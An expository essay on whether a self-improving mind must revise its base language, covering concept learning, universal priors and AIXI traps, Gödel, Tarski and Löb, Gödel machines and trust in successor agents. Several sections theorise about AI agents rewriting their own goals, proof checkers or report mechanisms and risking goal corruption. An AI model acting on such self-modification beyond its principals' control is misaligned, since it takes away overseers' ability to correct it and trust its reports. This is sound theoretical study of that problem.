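The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that learning cannot make a mind's language more expressive. To learn a concept, he held, is to guess what it applies to and test the guess. Suppose the blocks program has to learn the word "tower" from examples. It must at some point test the hypothesis that the word applies to any clear block that rests on another. On and Clear are enough to state this, so the program could express the concept before it learned the word. If it could not express the concept, as it cannot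 express Heavy, it could not state the correct hypothesis, let alone test it. Fodor concluded that a mind can express at birth anything it will ever be able to express, and that most of the concepts behind single words must be innate. If he is right, everyone already has a permanent base language.

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) with the example of number. Infants can keep track of three or four objects and roughly compare larger quantities, but neither ability lets them think about exactly seven things. Toddlers learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as they learn a nursery rhyme. For months, a child may hand over one toy when asked for one, and a handful when asked for any other number. Later the child learns "two", then "three". Usually at about age three and a half or four, the child realises that each word in the list means one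 more than the word before it, and can then work out what "seven" means. On Carey's view, the number words began as placeholders with almost no meaning, and by giving them meaning the child gained a concept that it could not have expressed in its earlier thought.

A follower of Fodor can ask how the child arrived at that last idea. To guess that the next word means one more, the child must already be able to think of "next" and "one more". The question is fair, but the two sides may be using "express" differently. Fodor's argument concerns what a mind could express by some combination of its basic concepts, however long. In this sense, Python could already express everything it can compute on the day it was released, including programs nobody has written yet. Carey's evidence is about what children can actually think at a given age, which clearly grows.

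Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, suggests how a mind could begin with almost no concepts and still be able to express any computation. The proposed base is combinatory logic, which has two basic symbols, each with a rule for rewriting expressions:

K x y → x

S x y z → x z (y z)

K keeps the first of the two things after it and discards the second. S hands z to both x and y, then applies the first result to the second. Neither has anything to do with truth or number. But let I be the expression S K K, which returns whatever comes after it unchanged:

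S K K x → K x (K x) → x

Now let K stand for "true" and K I for "false". Since K picks the first of two items and K I picks the second, we can define "not" and "and":

not p = p false true

p and q = p q false

If p is true, "not p" picks the first item, which is false. If p is false, it picks the second, which is true. "True and q" gives q, and "false and q" gives false, as they should. These definitions build "not" and "and" from two rules for rearranging symbols.

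Piantadosi's learner works in the opposite direction. It starts with a few facts about how some symbols relate to each other, such as that "not true" is false, and searches for expressions in S and K that reproduce them, giving priority to those that are simple and quick to run. The best expressions often produce sensible results for combinations outside the starting facts. The method also works for numbers, magnets and who dominates whom in a group of animals.

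*Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood* (2016) likewise points out that combinatory logic builds in hardly anything except rules for composing functions, and that any computation can follow from those rules. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2023) uses this logic as the base for a learner that reasons about objects with spots, stripes and segments. The learner starts with operations such as counting an object's stripes or multiplying two numbers, and saves useful pieces of program to build new concepts from.

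Fodor's conclusion about expressive power still holds, because S and K can express every computation from the start. His conclusion about innate concepts does not, because a mind that could build the concept of a carburettor out of S and K doesn't already have that concept at birth. Piantadosi's construction shows that a mind can acquire concepts its designers never listed while its base stays fixed and extremely small, though it doesn't show that brains use combinatory logic.

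### Why the choice of base still matters

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to think that it matters which language a learner has, even when two languages can express exactly the same things. His example uses an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those that miners dig up in 2031 will be blue.

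We cannot determine by logic alone whether "green" and "blue" are more natural words than "grue" and "bleen". The definition of "grue" mentions a date, which can make the word seem artificial. Goodman answered this objection by adding "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before 2030 and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", and would think that our word was the one with a date in it.

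Program lengths make the effect easy to calculate. Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that a learner should give each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in its description. Suppose it takes 10 bits to define one pair of colour words from the other. A learner whose base language contains "green" will think the green hypothesis 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as probable as the grue one. For a learner whose base language contains "grue", the odds are reversed. Observing emeralds before 2030 won't change either learner's odds, since both hypotheses predict the same observations until then.

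In this example, the second learner expects a blue emerald in 2030, sees a green one and drops the hypothesis after that single mistake. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the general result. When a learner of Solomonoff's kind predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of its mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. By the invariance theorem, a different base adds only a constant to this limit. The constant might be in the thousands, but the learner eventually stops making mistakes.

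Leike and Hutter prove that a mind that also has to act may never recover. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that nobody could build because it considers every environment a program could describe. AIXI gives each environment a starting probability based on the length of its program, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

For any policy that a program can follow, such as never picking up the blue block, there is a trap environment that behaves normally while the agent sticks to the policy and never gives it reward again once it deviates. Leike and Hutter construct a universal language in which this trap has a very short description. The trap starts with a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary mixture of environments starts with a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. While the agent follows the policy, the trap and the mixture make the same predictions, so no experience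 can change the odds between them.

Let ε be 0.01, on a scale where the best possible reward is 1. The agent gives the trap a probability of 1/1.01, or about 0.99. If it deviates from the policy, it can expect at most 0.01/1.01, which is slightly less than 0.01. So as long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from following the policy, it will follow it. It therefore never touches the blue block or learns that nothing would have happened if it had.

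The bad language is disturbingly close to a good one. Running the ordinary universal language on the bad one takes at most 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. A constant that would be negligible for storing records can therefore leave an agent stuck for ever. Leike and Hutter point out that such an agent might predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing, although it could do much better if it tried.

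A different machine makes an agent with a limited lifetime indifferent between its actions. Every program on this machine starts with a string of random bits that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all the scramblings, no action looks better than any other.

Leike and Hutter discuss making the agent explore more, so that it sometimes tests actions it would avoid under its prior. Its average shortfall from the best possible performance then tends to zero, whatever its base language is. But the agent has to try things it has good reason to think are extremely damaging or dangerous. It could also meet this standard by falling into a real trap, where doing as well as possible means very little.

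These results are evidence against treating a universal base as neutral, but they don't show that a mind would have to replace it. The problem comes from the starting probabilities, which designers could calculate in some other way while keeping the language. The results are also a problem for anyone who treats reflective stability as a sign of quality. If the trap included a penalty for self-editing, the agent would keep its bad language for ever, and given its own beliefs, that would be the right choice.

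Müller made a serious attempt to avoid these problems by finding the most natural universal computer. But two universal computers can give the same string very different probabilities. If the string s records the results of a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal computer with random input will print s with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second computer could print s whenever its input is 0, and imitate the first if the input starts with 1. It would also be universal, but it would print s more than half the time.

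The second computer looks contrived, and Müller noticed that this makes it hard to imitate. The ordinary computer needs all of s to imitate it, while the second computer can imitate the ordinary one after a single extra bit. So Müller imagined a random walk among universal computers, in which each step gives the current computer a random bit and moves to the computer it then imitates. If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, the share of time it spent at each computer would measure how natural that computer was.

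The walk has no stationary distribution, because it can move along an endless series of machines for ever. Müller constructs universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which Mᵢ reads i random bits. If the bits are all zeros, Mᵢ imitates an ordinary computer, and otherwise it imitates the next machine in the series. The probability of going on to the next machine is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂ and 7/8 at M₃, and it keeps rising towards 1. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of never turning back.

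Müller's approach works for some restricted collections of computers, but someone has to choose the collection. Müller shows that if one collection works, renaming every computer's outputs gives another that works equally well. Mathematics gives no reason to prefer one way of coding the world into strings over another, much as it gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue". Müller expects every attempt to remove this arbitrariness to fail for the same reason.

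The theorem does not predict that self-modifying minds will drift from language to language, because Müller's walk moves at random, whereas a mind would change its base only if it expected to gain. If anything, the lack of a best universal computer removes one motive for changing, since there is no ideal base to move towards. Designers who want a permanent base will therefore have to choose one for practical reasons, such as speed, ease of checking, or a vocabulary that suits the world it will be used in.

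### What a fixed base leaves open

Kaarel replied to Byrnes that an algorithm which can turn into any better system no longer does the important work. The same applies to a base language. The more easily it can express every other language, the less it determines how a mind thinks. Someone who knows the rules for S and K knows nothing about the beliefs of a mind built from them, and all of that mind's new ways of thinking would be in the structures built on top of those rules.

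This seems right about discovery and understanding. Lean's kernel would accept a library of 200,000 dull identities as readily as it accepts Mathlib, so the kernel can't be what makes Mathlib worth having. But Mathlib relies on the kernel to check its proofs. A kernel flaw that let someone prove 0 = 1 would put every theorem in the library in doubt, while a badly chosen definition affects only the theorems that use it. Nothing suggests that checking steps against rules needs endless new ideas the way finding proofs does. So a base language can matter a great deal without having to keep changing, as Kaarel himself suggests in his remark about the axioms of set theory.

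On this view, the main remaining disagreement is over what designers gain by fixing the language. They gain a permanent standard for checking proofs, but not a permanent list of concepts they can read.

In the early 1990s, George Kampis, a Hungarian philosopher of science, made the more radical claim that some systems cannot be captured by any fixed description. He agrees that ordinary programs can be, since even a program that rewrites itself runs on a processor with a fixed set of instructions.

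Living cells are different, according to Kampis, because they produce their own parts, and new parts can change what the old ones do. A cell reads DNA three letters at a time, so it can read GATGACT as GAT, GAC or, if it starts one letter later, as ATG, ACT. Some viruses make two proteins from the same stretch of DNA this way. Kampis calls each of these ways of reading a "reading frame", and extends the term to any context that gives a molecule a new effect. A list of reading frames can always grow, because the next molecule may create a context that nobody had thought of. Kampis concludes that no algorithm with a fixed set of frames can capture such a system, and that a mind that creates new meanings may work the same way.

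An endless list doesn't imply an indescribable system. The blocks language has infinitely many formulas, and a few rules of grammar describe them all. A universal computer can imitate infinitely many machines, though its designers never listed them. Similarly, a program that calculated how atoms move would not need a list of reading frames, because the frames would emerge from the calculation. To rule out such a program, Kampis would have to show that molecules do something no computation can reproduce, and overlapping genes don't show that. The argument is much stronger against a fixed working vocabulary, because a biologist who tried to list every gene function in advance would keep having to extend the list.

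Kampis is also right that a system can be open to things from outside. A universal language can express everything a program can do with its inputs, but it can't supply inputs the program lacks. If a magnetic block and an ordinary one produce the same readings in a robot's camera and motors, no definition in any language will help the robot tell them apart. If an engineer then fits a compass, or the robot builds one, the new readings are only more numbers, so the grammar of the base language can stay the same. But the robot now needs a symbol for what the needle responds to, and someone, or the robot itself, has to decide what that symbol means.

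## What a fixed formal system cannot say or prove about itself

A mind might also outgrow its language just by reasoning about itself. People often cite Tarski's theorem, which is about what a language can express, as evidence that this must happen. They also cite Gödel's, which is about what a set of axioms can prove, but a system can add axioms without changing its language.

### Truth needs a new word

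Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how a theory about numbers can also be about sentences, by coding sentences as numbers. For example, if the code for 0 is 11 and the code for the equals sign is 12, the sentence 0 = 0 has the code 111211. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code of a sentence φ. Any check that a program can perform on strings becomes a calculation with codes, and the language of arithmetic can express all such calculations. A program can check proofs in PA, so the language has a formula Proof(x, y), which holds if x is the code of a proof in PA of the sentence with code y.

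Sentences can even refer to themselves this way. According to the diagonal lemma, for any formula P(x) there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves

ψ ↔ P(⌜ψ⌝)

To build ψ, let sub(n) be the code of the sentence we get by putting the number n in place of the variable in the formula with code n. Let d be the code of the formula P(sub(x)). Putting d in place of x gives the sentence P(sub(d)), which we call ψ. By definition, sub(d) is the code of ψ, so ψ is true exactly if P holds of ψ's own code.

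Tarski's theorem follows in a few lines. Suppose some formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic held of the codes of all true sentences of arithmetic and of no others. The diagonal lemma, with ¬True(x) as P(x), gives a sentence λ such that

λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝)

But True(⌜λ⌝) is supposed to hold exactly if λ is true. So λ is true exactly if it is not true, which is impossible. The language of arithmetic therefore cannot define arithmetic truth, as *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states the theorem. The argument uses little more than negation and some arithmetic, so the language of set theory can't define truth for all its own sentences either.

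A system can express arithmetic truth by adding a new predicate, True, to its signature, with axioms such as the rule that φ ∧ ψ is true exactly when φ and ψ both are. But this predicate covers only the sentences of the old language. The enlarged language also has sentences that contain True, and by the same argument it can't define truth for those. They need a further predicate, True₂, and so on without end. This gives a mind a reason to keep adding words that doesn't depend on Kaarel's claim that mathematics is inexhaustible.

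This is a fairly mild reason, however, because arithmetic can already define truth for sentences up to any given level of complexity, which is roughly the number of times "for all" and "there is" alternate in them. Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) relies on these partial truth predicates. Set theory can define truth for all of arithmetic using only ∈. Designers could also put True, True₂, True₃ and the rest into the signature from the start, although the resulting language still couldn't define its own truth. Saul Kripke showed in 1975 that a language can even contain its own truth predicate if some sentences, including λ, are neither true nor false. Such a language can't correctly state that λ is not true.

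A system has to extend its working language to express truth at every level, but its base language, the programming language it is written in, can stay the same. A Python program that derives theorems of arithmetic needs only a few more lines to derive theorems about True, because it treats both as strings. Tarski's theorem limits what the sentences of a language can define under a fixed interpretation, not which strings a program can produce.

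### A similar argument about meaning

Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, uses the diagonal lemma to defend a much stronger claim about Harnad's problem of how symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them. Liu concludes that connecting symbols to the world is an endless process that no algorithm can carry out. A valid proof of this would support unending revision far more directly than Tarski's theorem does.

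In Liu's model, some symbols are grounded, meaning that they get their meanings from experience, and the system defines other symbols in terms of further symbols. A sentence is groundable if a chain of definitions leads from it to at least one grounded symbol. If only finitely many symbols are grounded, a program can check this property, so the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence P such that

P ↔ ¬Groundable(⌜P⌝)

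If P is groundable, then P is false and the system can prove ¬P. Liu treats this as a contradiction and infers that P is not groundable, although the system can prove it. The system would then need new experience to give P a meaning.

The contradiction doesn't follow, because the definition doesn't require groundable sentences to be true. The system can refute On(a, a), "block a is on itself", even if every word in it is grounded. P could also be a false sentence made of grounded words. Gödel's original argument avoids this gap because it uses provability. If a system proved a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, it could also prove that it had done so, and would contradict itself. Liu could repair the step by counting only true sentences as groundable, but then calling P ungroundable would no longer mean that it lacked a connection to experience.

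Liu's theorem that no fixed algorithm can manage the process has the same gap, because it applies this result to the system and the algorithm together. Liu also argues that no internal rule could ground P, because P would become false after the system had proved it. But that is only a change over time, as when at(I, desk) became false in McCarthy's example. Liu also argues that a system can't deduce a name for an experience it hasn't had, but it doesn't need to. A rule such as "give the next unused name to any reading that matches no known kind" covers experiences nobody has foreseen. Robots may well need new symbols whenever they get new sensors, but Liu's proof does not show that no algorithm could choose them.

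### Consistency needs only a new axiom

A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction. For PA, this sentence expresses its consistency:

∀x ¬Proof(x, ⌜0 = 1⌝)

Con(PA) is the arithmetical sentence stating that PA is consistent, and Con(T) is the corresponding sentence for a theory T. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent, includes PA and has axioms that a program can list, then T does not prove Con(T). But T can already express Con(T), so a system that believes Con(T) can add it as an axiom without changing its signature, grammar or semantics. This is like the blocks program learning that no block is on itself, rather than adding the symbol Heavy.

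Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns when T can prove that its own proof of a sentence φ would be correct. This claim is written □φ → φ, where □φ is the sentence that T proves φ. By the theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ, so T can prove the claim only for sentences it can prove anyway. Levine (2026) states the theorem for PA in *Math for AI safety*, and it holds for T too. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1. □φ → φ is then equivalent to Con(T), so if T proved Con(T), it would also prove 0 = 1.

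Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. It also proves that if T doesn't prove φ, then adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means T proves φ.

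Löb's theorem can be used to prove that two programs will cooperate. Levine describes FairBot, a program for a game in which two players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play, each needs a proof about the other. Let φ be the sentence that both cooperate. If φ has a proof, both programs will find the proofs they need and cooperate, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, and they do cooperate.

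### Adding axioms without end

Adding Con(PA) to PA gives a stronger theory, PA₁, which doesn't prove its own consistency either. Adding Con(PA₁) gives PA₂, and so on. The theory that combines all of these proves each of them consistent, but by Gödel's theorem it still can't prove its own consistency. We can add its consistency statement too and continue in the same way.

No mechanical rule can complete this process. If a program could list every axiom the process would ever add, those axioms would form a single theory, and Gödel's theorem would apply to it.

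In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens if the process continues past all the finite stages. He found that, for any true claim a program could check number by number, some theory just past the finite stages proves it. For example, if every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach conjectured, then one of these theories proves it.

The method relies on a trick in how the finite stages are combined, which requires a program that lists them. Suppose this program lists PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on while checking even numbers for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If it finds one, it adds the combined theory's consistency statement to the list, which makes the combined theory inconsistent. The next stage has an axiom that the combined theory is consistent, so it proves that there is no counterexample. But nobody could know that this program lists only the intended theories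 without already knowing that the conjecture is true.

In 1962 Solomon Feferman went further by adding a stronger principle than consistency at each stage: if a theory proves that each particular number has a property, then all numbers have it. Some path through the resulting theories proves every true sentence of arithmetic, but again no algorithm can pick out such a path. A self-improving mind could keep strengthening its axioms for ever in the original language of arithmetic, though every stage would need some judgement that no fixed rule supplies.

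Adding a new word to the language can also let a system prove more. Suppose we add a predicate True to PA, with its basic axioms, and allow it in induction. The system can then prove that the axioms of PA are true, that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, and that 0 = 1 is not true. This gives a proof of Con(PA), so the extension is not conservative. If we add the same axioms but don't allow True in induction, the extension is conservative. A new word may therefore be a natural way to reach stronger axioms, and it can also make proofs far shorter. But Gödel's theorem does not make a new word necessary.

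### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which assigns a score to each possible future. The axioms also cover probability, so the program can prove statements about expected scores in an uncertain world.

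Before the machine runs a proposed rewrite, it must prove a statement of this form:

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing the search

The value of continuing the search includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber therefore argues that if the axioms are consistent, making an accepted rewrite is better than waiting for another. In a variant of the rule, the rewrite need only be at least as good as waiting. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. when the shops close at 8:30. It can't work out the best route in time, but it may be able to prove that it should leave now and decide the details on the way.

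The machine may rewrite everything, including its proof searcher, except for a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock. It may replace its axioms with theorems it has derived from them, which can save time but doesn't let it prove anything new. It may even change its utility function if the new one is better according to the old one. If the best thing it can do is press a lever forever, it may delete the proof searcher.

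The language is therefore not fixed, but the old language has to be good enough to justify the new one. The machine doesn't need a word for weight to prove that a new vocabulary will bring more reward. It does need axioms strong enough to link the new vocabulary to reward. Schmidhuber accepts that it must ignore improvements it can't prove. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, tests its rewrites instead of proving them.)

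A rewrite could also change what the machine's sentences mean. One instruction reads part of the machine's memory, which may contain input from the world, and adds a theorem reporting what it found there. This instruction plays much the same role as the robot's camera code. The machine can rewrite it, so the machine's reports will keep their meaning only if that helps to maximise utility as the axioms describe it.

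*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check can accept every improvement and nothing else. Suppose a program scores 1 if it prints 1 and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. A proposed replacement runs the checker on its own code, then prints 0 if the checker accepts it and 1 if the checker rejects it. If the checker accepts the replacement, it has accepted a program no better than the current one, and if it rejects the replacement, it has rejected an improvement. Any checker that always gives an answer must make one of these mistakes. Changing the language would not help, because the result holds for every program.

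A checker can avoid the problem by running each of a limited number of candidates for a limited time. It can then find any improvement among them, but only as measured by this short test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites that each raise the test score and lower the true score.

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty for agents that act only on proofs. Suppose robot A reasons in a theory T and carries out an action x only if T proves Safe(x), meaning that x won't cause any harm. A is thinking of building a successor, B, which will follow the same rule with the same theory. B will see situations that A hasn't seen and may think faster, so A can't predict B's actions one by one. It has to reason about them in general:

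1. If B carries out x, then T proves Safe(x). A knows this because it is B's rule.
2. A wants to conclude that if B carries out x, then x really is safe.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, A needs □Safe(x) → Safe(x) for every x that B might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(x) → Safe(x) only if T already proves Safe(x).

A could therefore complete this argument only if T proved that everything B might choose is safe. If one of B's options is to drop a block on someone's foot, T would have to prove that this is safe too. So A cannot approve B, even though B is exactly as careful as A. The same kind of argument fails for A's own future decisions. According to Arbital, an agent that can't trust its own reasoning may have no reason to think its continued existence is valuable.

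A robot can approve a successor that uses the same language but weaker axioms. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves about safety is correct. A robot that uses T₅ can then approve one that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on. After five replacements, the robot uses T₀ and can't approve any successor this way.

The Gödel machine does not obviously escape this limit. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine cannot prove in general that they will be without assuming that whatever it proves is true.

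Limiting an agent's general trust to its short proofs doesn't avoid the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most k symbols. Roughly, suppose a theory can prove that, for all large k, a claim about k holds if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then, for large enough k, the claim does have such a proof.

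### Weaker theories and stronger assumptions

One way round the obstacle is to use a theory so weak that Gödel's theorem does not apply. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, studies theories with an axiom stating that the theory itself, including that axiom, is consistent. The diagonal lemma can be used to write such an axiom for PA, but adding it would make PA inconsistent. Willard avoids this by weakening the arithmetic. Some of his theories can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Those whose consistency axiom covers ordinary proofs, and not just proofs of a restricted type, can't even prove that every number has a successor. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) does something similar with sets.

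This would be a serious drawback for a robot that needs mathematics to plan. The robot also needs more than consistency, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. For example, PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA) is consistent, since PA can't refute that axiom, but the axiom is false.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took the opposite approach and added a strong assumption. Working in the proof checker HOL4, they assumed that a certain enormous set exists, which HOL4's ordinary axioms can't prove. They used this set to build a model of HOL4's logic inside the logic itself. Everything the logic proves is true in the model, so if they could show that a sentence meant the same inside the model as outside, they could infer the sentence from the fact that it was provable.

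Fallenstein and Kumar automated this step, which addresses meaning as well as proof, because the guarantee is worthless unless "safe" refers to the same thing for the successor as for its predecessor. However, the extra assumption means that the original system trusts one weaker than itself. To support repeated replacement, they assumed an endless series of these sets and left open which level a system was using, so that its successor could use the same rule one level down. Each generation still trusts a lower level, but the designers don't have to set the number of replacements in advance.

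A theory that lets a system approve its successors too freely could also make the system fail at its task, even though every decision has a proof. Suppose a robot has to press a button once but may leave the job to a later version of itself. If each version can prove that a later one will press the button, each has a reason to wait, and none ever presses it. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

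### Checking each proof as it arrives

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), the logician Sergei Artemov argues that Gödel's theorem was never the barrier people took it for. He treats consistency as a series of statements, one for each derivation, rather than as the single sentence Con(PA). That sentence also covers nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. In some models of PA, a nonstandard number satisfies the formula for being a proof of 0 = 1, but it doesn't encode a real proof.

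PA has what Artemov calls a selector proof of the series. This consists of a program that takes any x and produces a proof that x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, together with a proof in PA that the program always succeeds.

Grobner (2026) explains in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that such a program can be trivial. If x is not a proof of 0 = 1, the program writes out the check that confirms this. If x is such a proof, the program still proves that it isn't, because anything follows from a contradiction. This works even for an inconsistent theory, so Artemov also requires a mathematical argument that the derivation can't end in 0 = 1. For PA, the argument is that any one derivation contains only sentences of limited complexity, so a partial truth predicate covers all of them. Every line of the derivation is true under that predicate,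 but 0 = 1 is not.

Grobner gives a version for set theory that finds the finitely many axioms a derivation uses and proves them consistent. Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows that PA can even give selector proofs of consistency for some theories slightly stronger than itself. But by Gödel's theorem, PA still cannot prove Con(PA).

Artemov suggests that this removes supposed logical barriers to AI that verifies itself. It does help with one proof at a time, because for any particular p and φ, PA proves that if p is a proof of φ, then φ is true. Robot A could therefore keep running and check each of B's proofs before B acted. But A still couldn't prove in advance that everything B will ever prove is true, as it must before it can switch itself off and leave B in charge.

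### Probability instead of proof

In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a language that could talk about its own probabilities. Its signature includes a symbol ℙ for the probability that the system gives to a sentence. Now consider a sentence G for which

G ↔ ℙ(⌜G⌝) < 0.5

G is true exactly when the system gives it a probability below 0.5. If the system gives G a probability of 0.3 and knows this exactly, it should be certain that G is true. If it gives G a probability of 0.5 or more and knows this, it should be certain that G is false. So it can't know its own probability for G exactly. But it can give G a probability of 0.5 and be certain only that this probability lies in a range such as 0.499 to 0.501. It can also be certain of any narrower range around 0.5, while remaining unsure whether the value is very slightly below 0.5.

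This gives a fixed language something close to its own truth predicate, without the endless series True, True₂, True₃. But no program can calculate these probabilities exactly, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call the system computationally infeasible in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to change itself. They say that a property "tiles" if agents with that property aren't motivated to change it. Their simplest theorem assumes that the agent chooses a complete policy in advance, with a response to everything it might observe, and that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without a rewrite, so rewriting can never be strictly better.

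They don't find this result very satisfying, because the agent makes all its decisions in one huge calculation and never has to trust a later self. In a more realistic theorem, the agent chooses one response at a time, and a self-modification can change only one other response. But the agent must also, in effect, know exactly how good its future choices will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

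*Understanding Trust* does not show that such an agent would keep its language. The paper treats it as unfair for an agent to be penalised for running on one type of processor or for being written in C++ instead of Python, and its assumption about outward behaviour rules out such cases. But a mind would usually change its language because the new one would let it think faster or find better plans. If it could produce the same behaviour just as easily in the old language, it would have no reason to switch.

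An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to make errors about its future choices and gives conditions under which the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. The proofs still assume that a rewrite changes one response and does not change how the agent forms beliefs. How to handle a successor with a separate system of beliefs remains an open problem, and a successor with a new language would presumably be harder still. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that an agent trust its successor approximately, over a limited period.

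### Does a self-improving system need this kind of trust?

In the essay on Arbital, Christiano doubts that the problem matters much for safety. People have no axiom that their reasoning is correct; they trust it, to the extent they do, because it has usually been right. Christiano thinks an AI should treat its own judgements like those of wise colleagues, as strong evidence that further evidence can overturn. If it learns that it gives a claim a probability of 49 per cent and that the claim is true, it can change its mind. An agent that reasons as well as people do could estimate a successor's value like any other uncertain quantity, and could work on the remaining difficulties itself.

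Christiano argues that "tens" of changes is a more realistic figure for a self-modifying AI than billions. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system almost 14 times as efficient (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8), and by then it has made much of the earlier work obsolete. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the total risk over ten rewrites would be about one in 100,000, whereas a billion rewrites could be expected to cause about a thousand corruptions. The argument assumes that engineers or the AI can test changes in batches and that failures are visible. Christiano expects that errors which subtly change a system's goals but leave it working well would be rare. If they were common, testing would give much weaker protection, and a proof would be more useful.

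Christiano also considers the worry that a first AI with the wrong standards of reasoning would pass them on forever. An AI that regarded some valid type of argument as a mistake would design successors that rejected it too. Christiano answers that a system that cares about making correct predictions will come to accept whatever patterns of reasoning lead to them. For example, a program could come to believe Con(PA) because mathematicians have used PA for over a century without finding a contradiction. It could likewise try out the predicate True and keep it if it helped.

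## How new vocabulary shortens proofs and searches

A new word can be worth having even if it adds nothing to what a system can express. In the blocks language, for example, we can define a series of predicates for how far one block is below another in a tower:

Down₀(x, y) ↔ On(x, y)

Down₁(x, y) ↔ ∃z (Down₀(x, z) ∧ Down₀(z, y))

Down₂(x, y) ↔ ∃z (Down₁(x, z) ∧ Down₁(z, y))

Down₁(x, y) means that y is two levels below x, Down₂ means four levels below, and each later predicate doubles the distance. These are ordinary definitions, so they form a conservative extension, and a program could replace each predicate with a formula about On. But each definition uses the previous one twice, so Downₙ expands to a formula with 2ⁿ copies of On. That is 1,024 copies for n = 10, enough to fill a few pages, and about 1.1 trillion for n = 40, although the 40 definitions fit on a single page.

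The old language sometimes has a shorter way to express the same thing. This formula is equivalent to Down₂(x, y), but it mentions Down₁ only once:

∃z ∀u ∀v (((u = x ∧ v = z) ∨ (u = z ∧ v = y)) → Down₁(u, v))

If we write every level this way, each adds about 30 symbols, and we can express Down₄₀ in a little over a thousand symbols with no new words. So the 2ⁿ figure applies to plain unfolding, which a clever writer can sometimes avoid. A program can also store a repeated formula once and point to it from two places, but the stored formula is then effectively a definition.

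### What lemmas save

A lemma is a theorem that someone proves once and then uses in other proofs. Suppose that water drips down through a tower:

∀x ∀y ((On(x, y) ∧ Wet(x)) → Wet(y))

We want to prove that if block a is wet and Down₄₀(a, b) holds, then b is wet. The axiom covers one level. Applying it twice, through the block halfway down, gives a lemma for two levels. Applying that lemma twice gives one for four levels, and so on. Forty lemmas of a few lines each are enough. Without lemmas, the proof has to use the axiom 1.1 trillion times, once for each level.

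The definitions alone would not have prevented this, because they shorten only the statement of the theorem. The lemmas shorten its proof, but they are much easier to write down with the new predicates.

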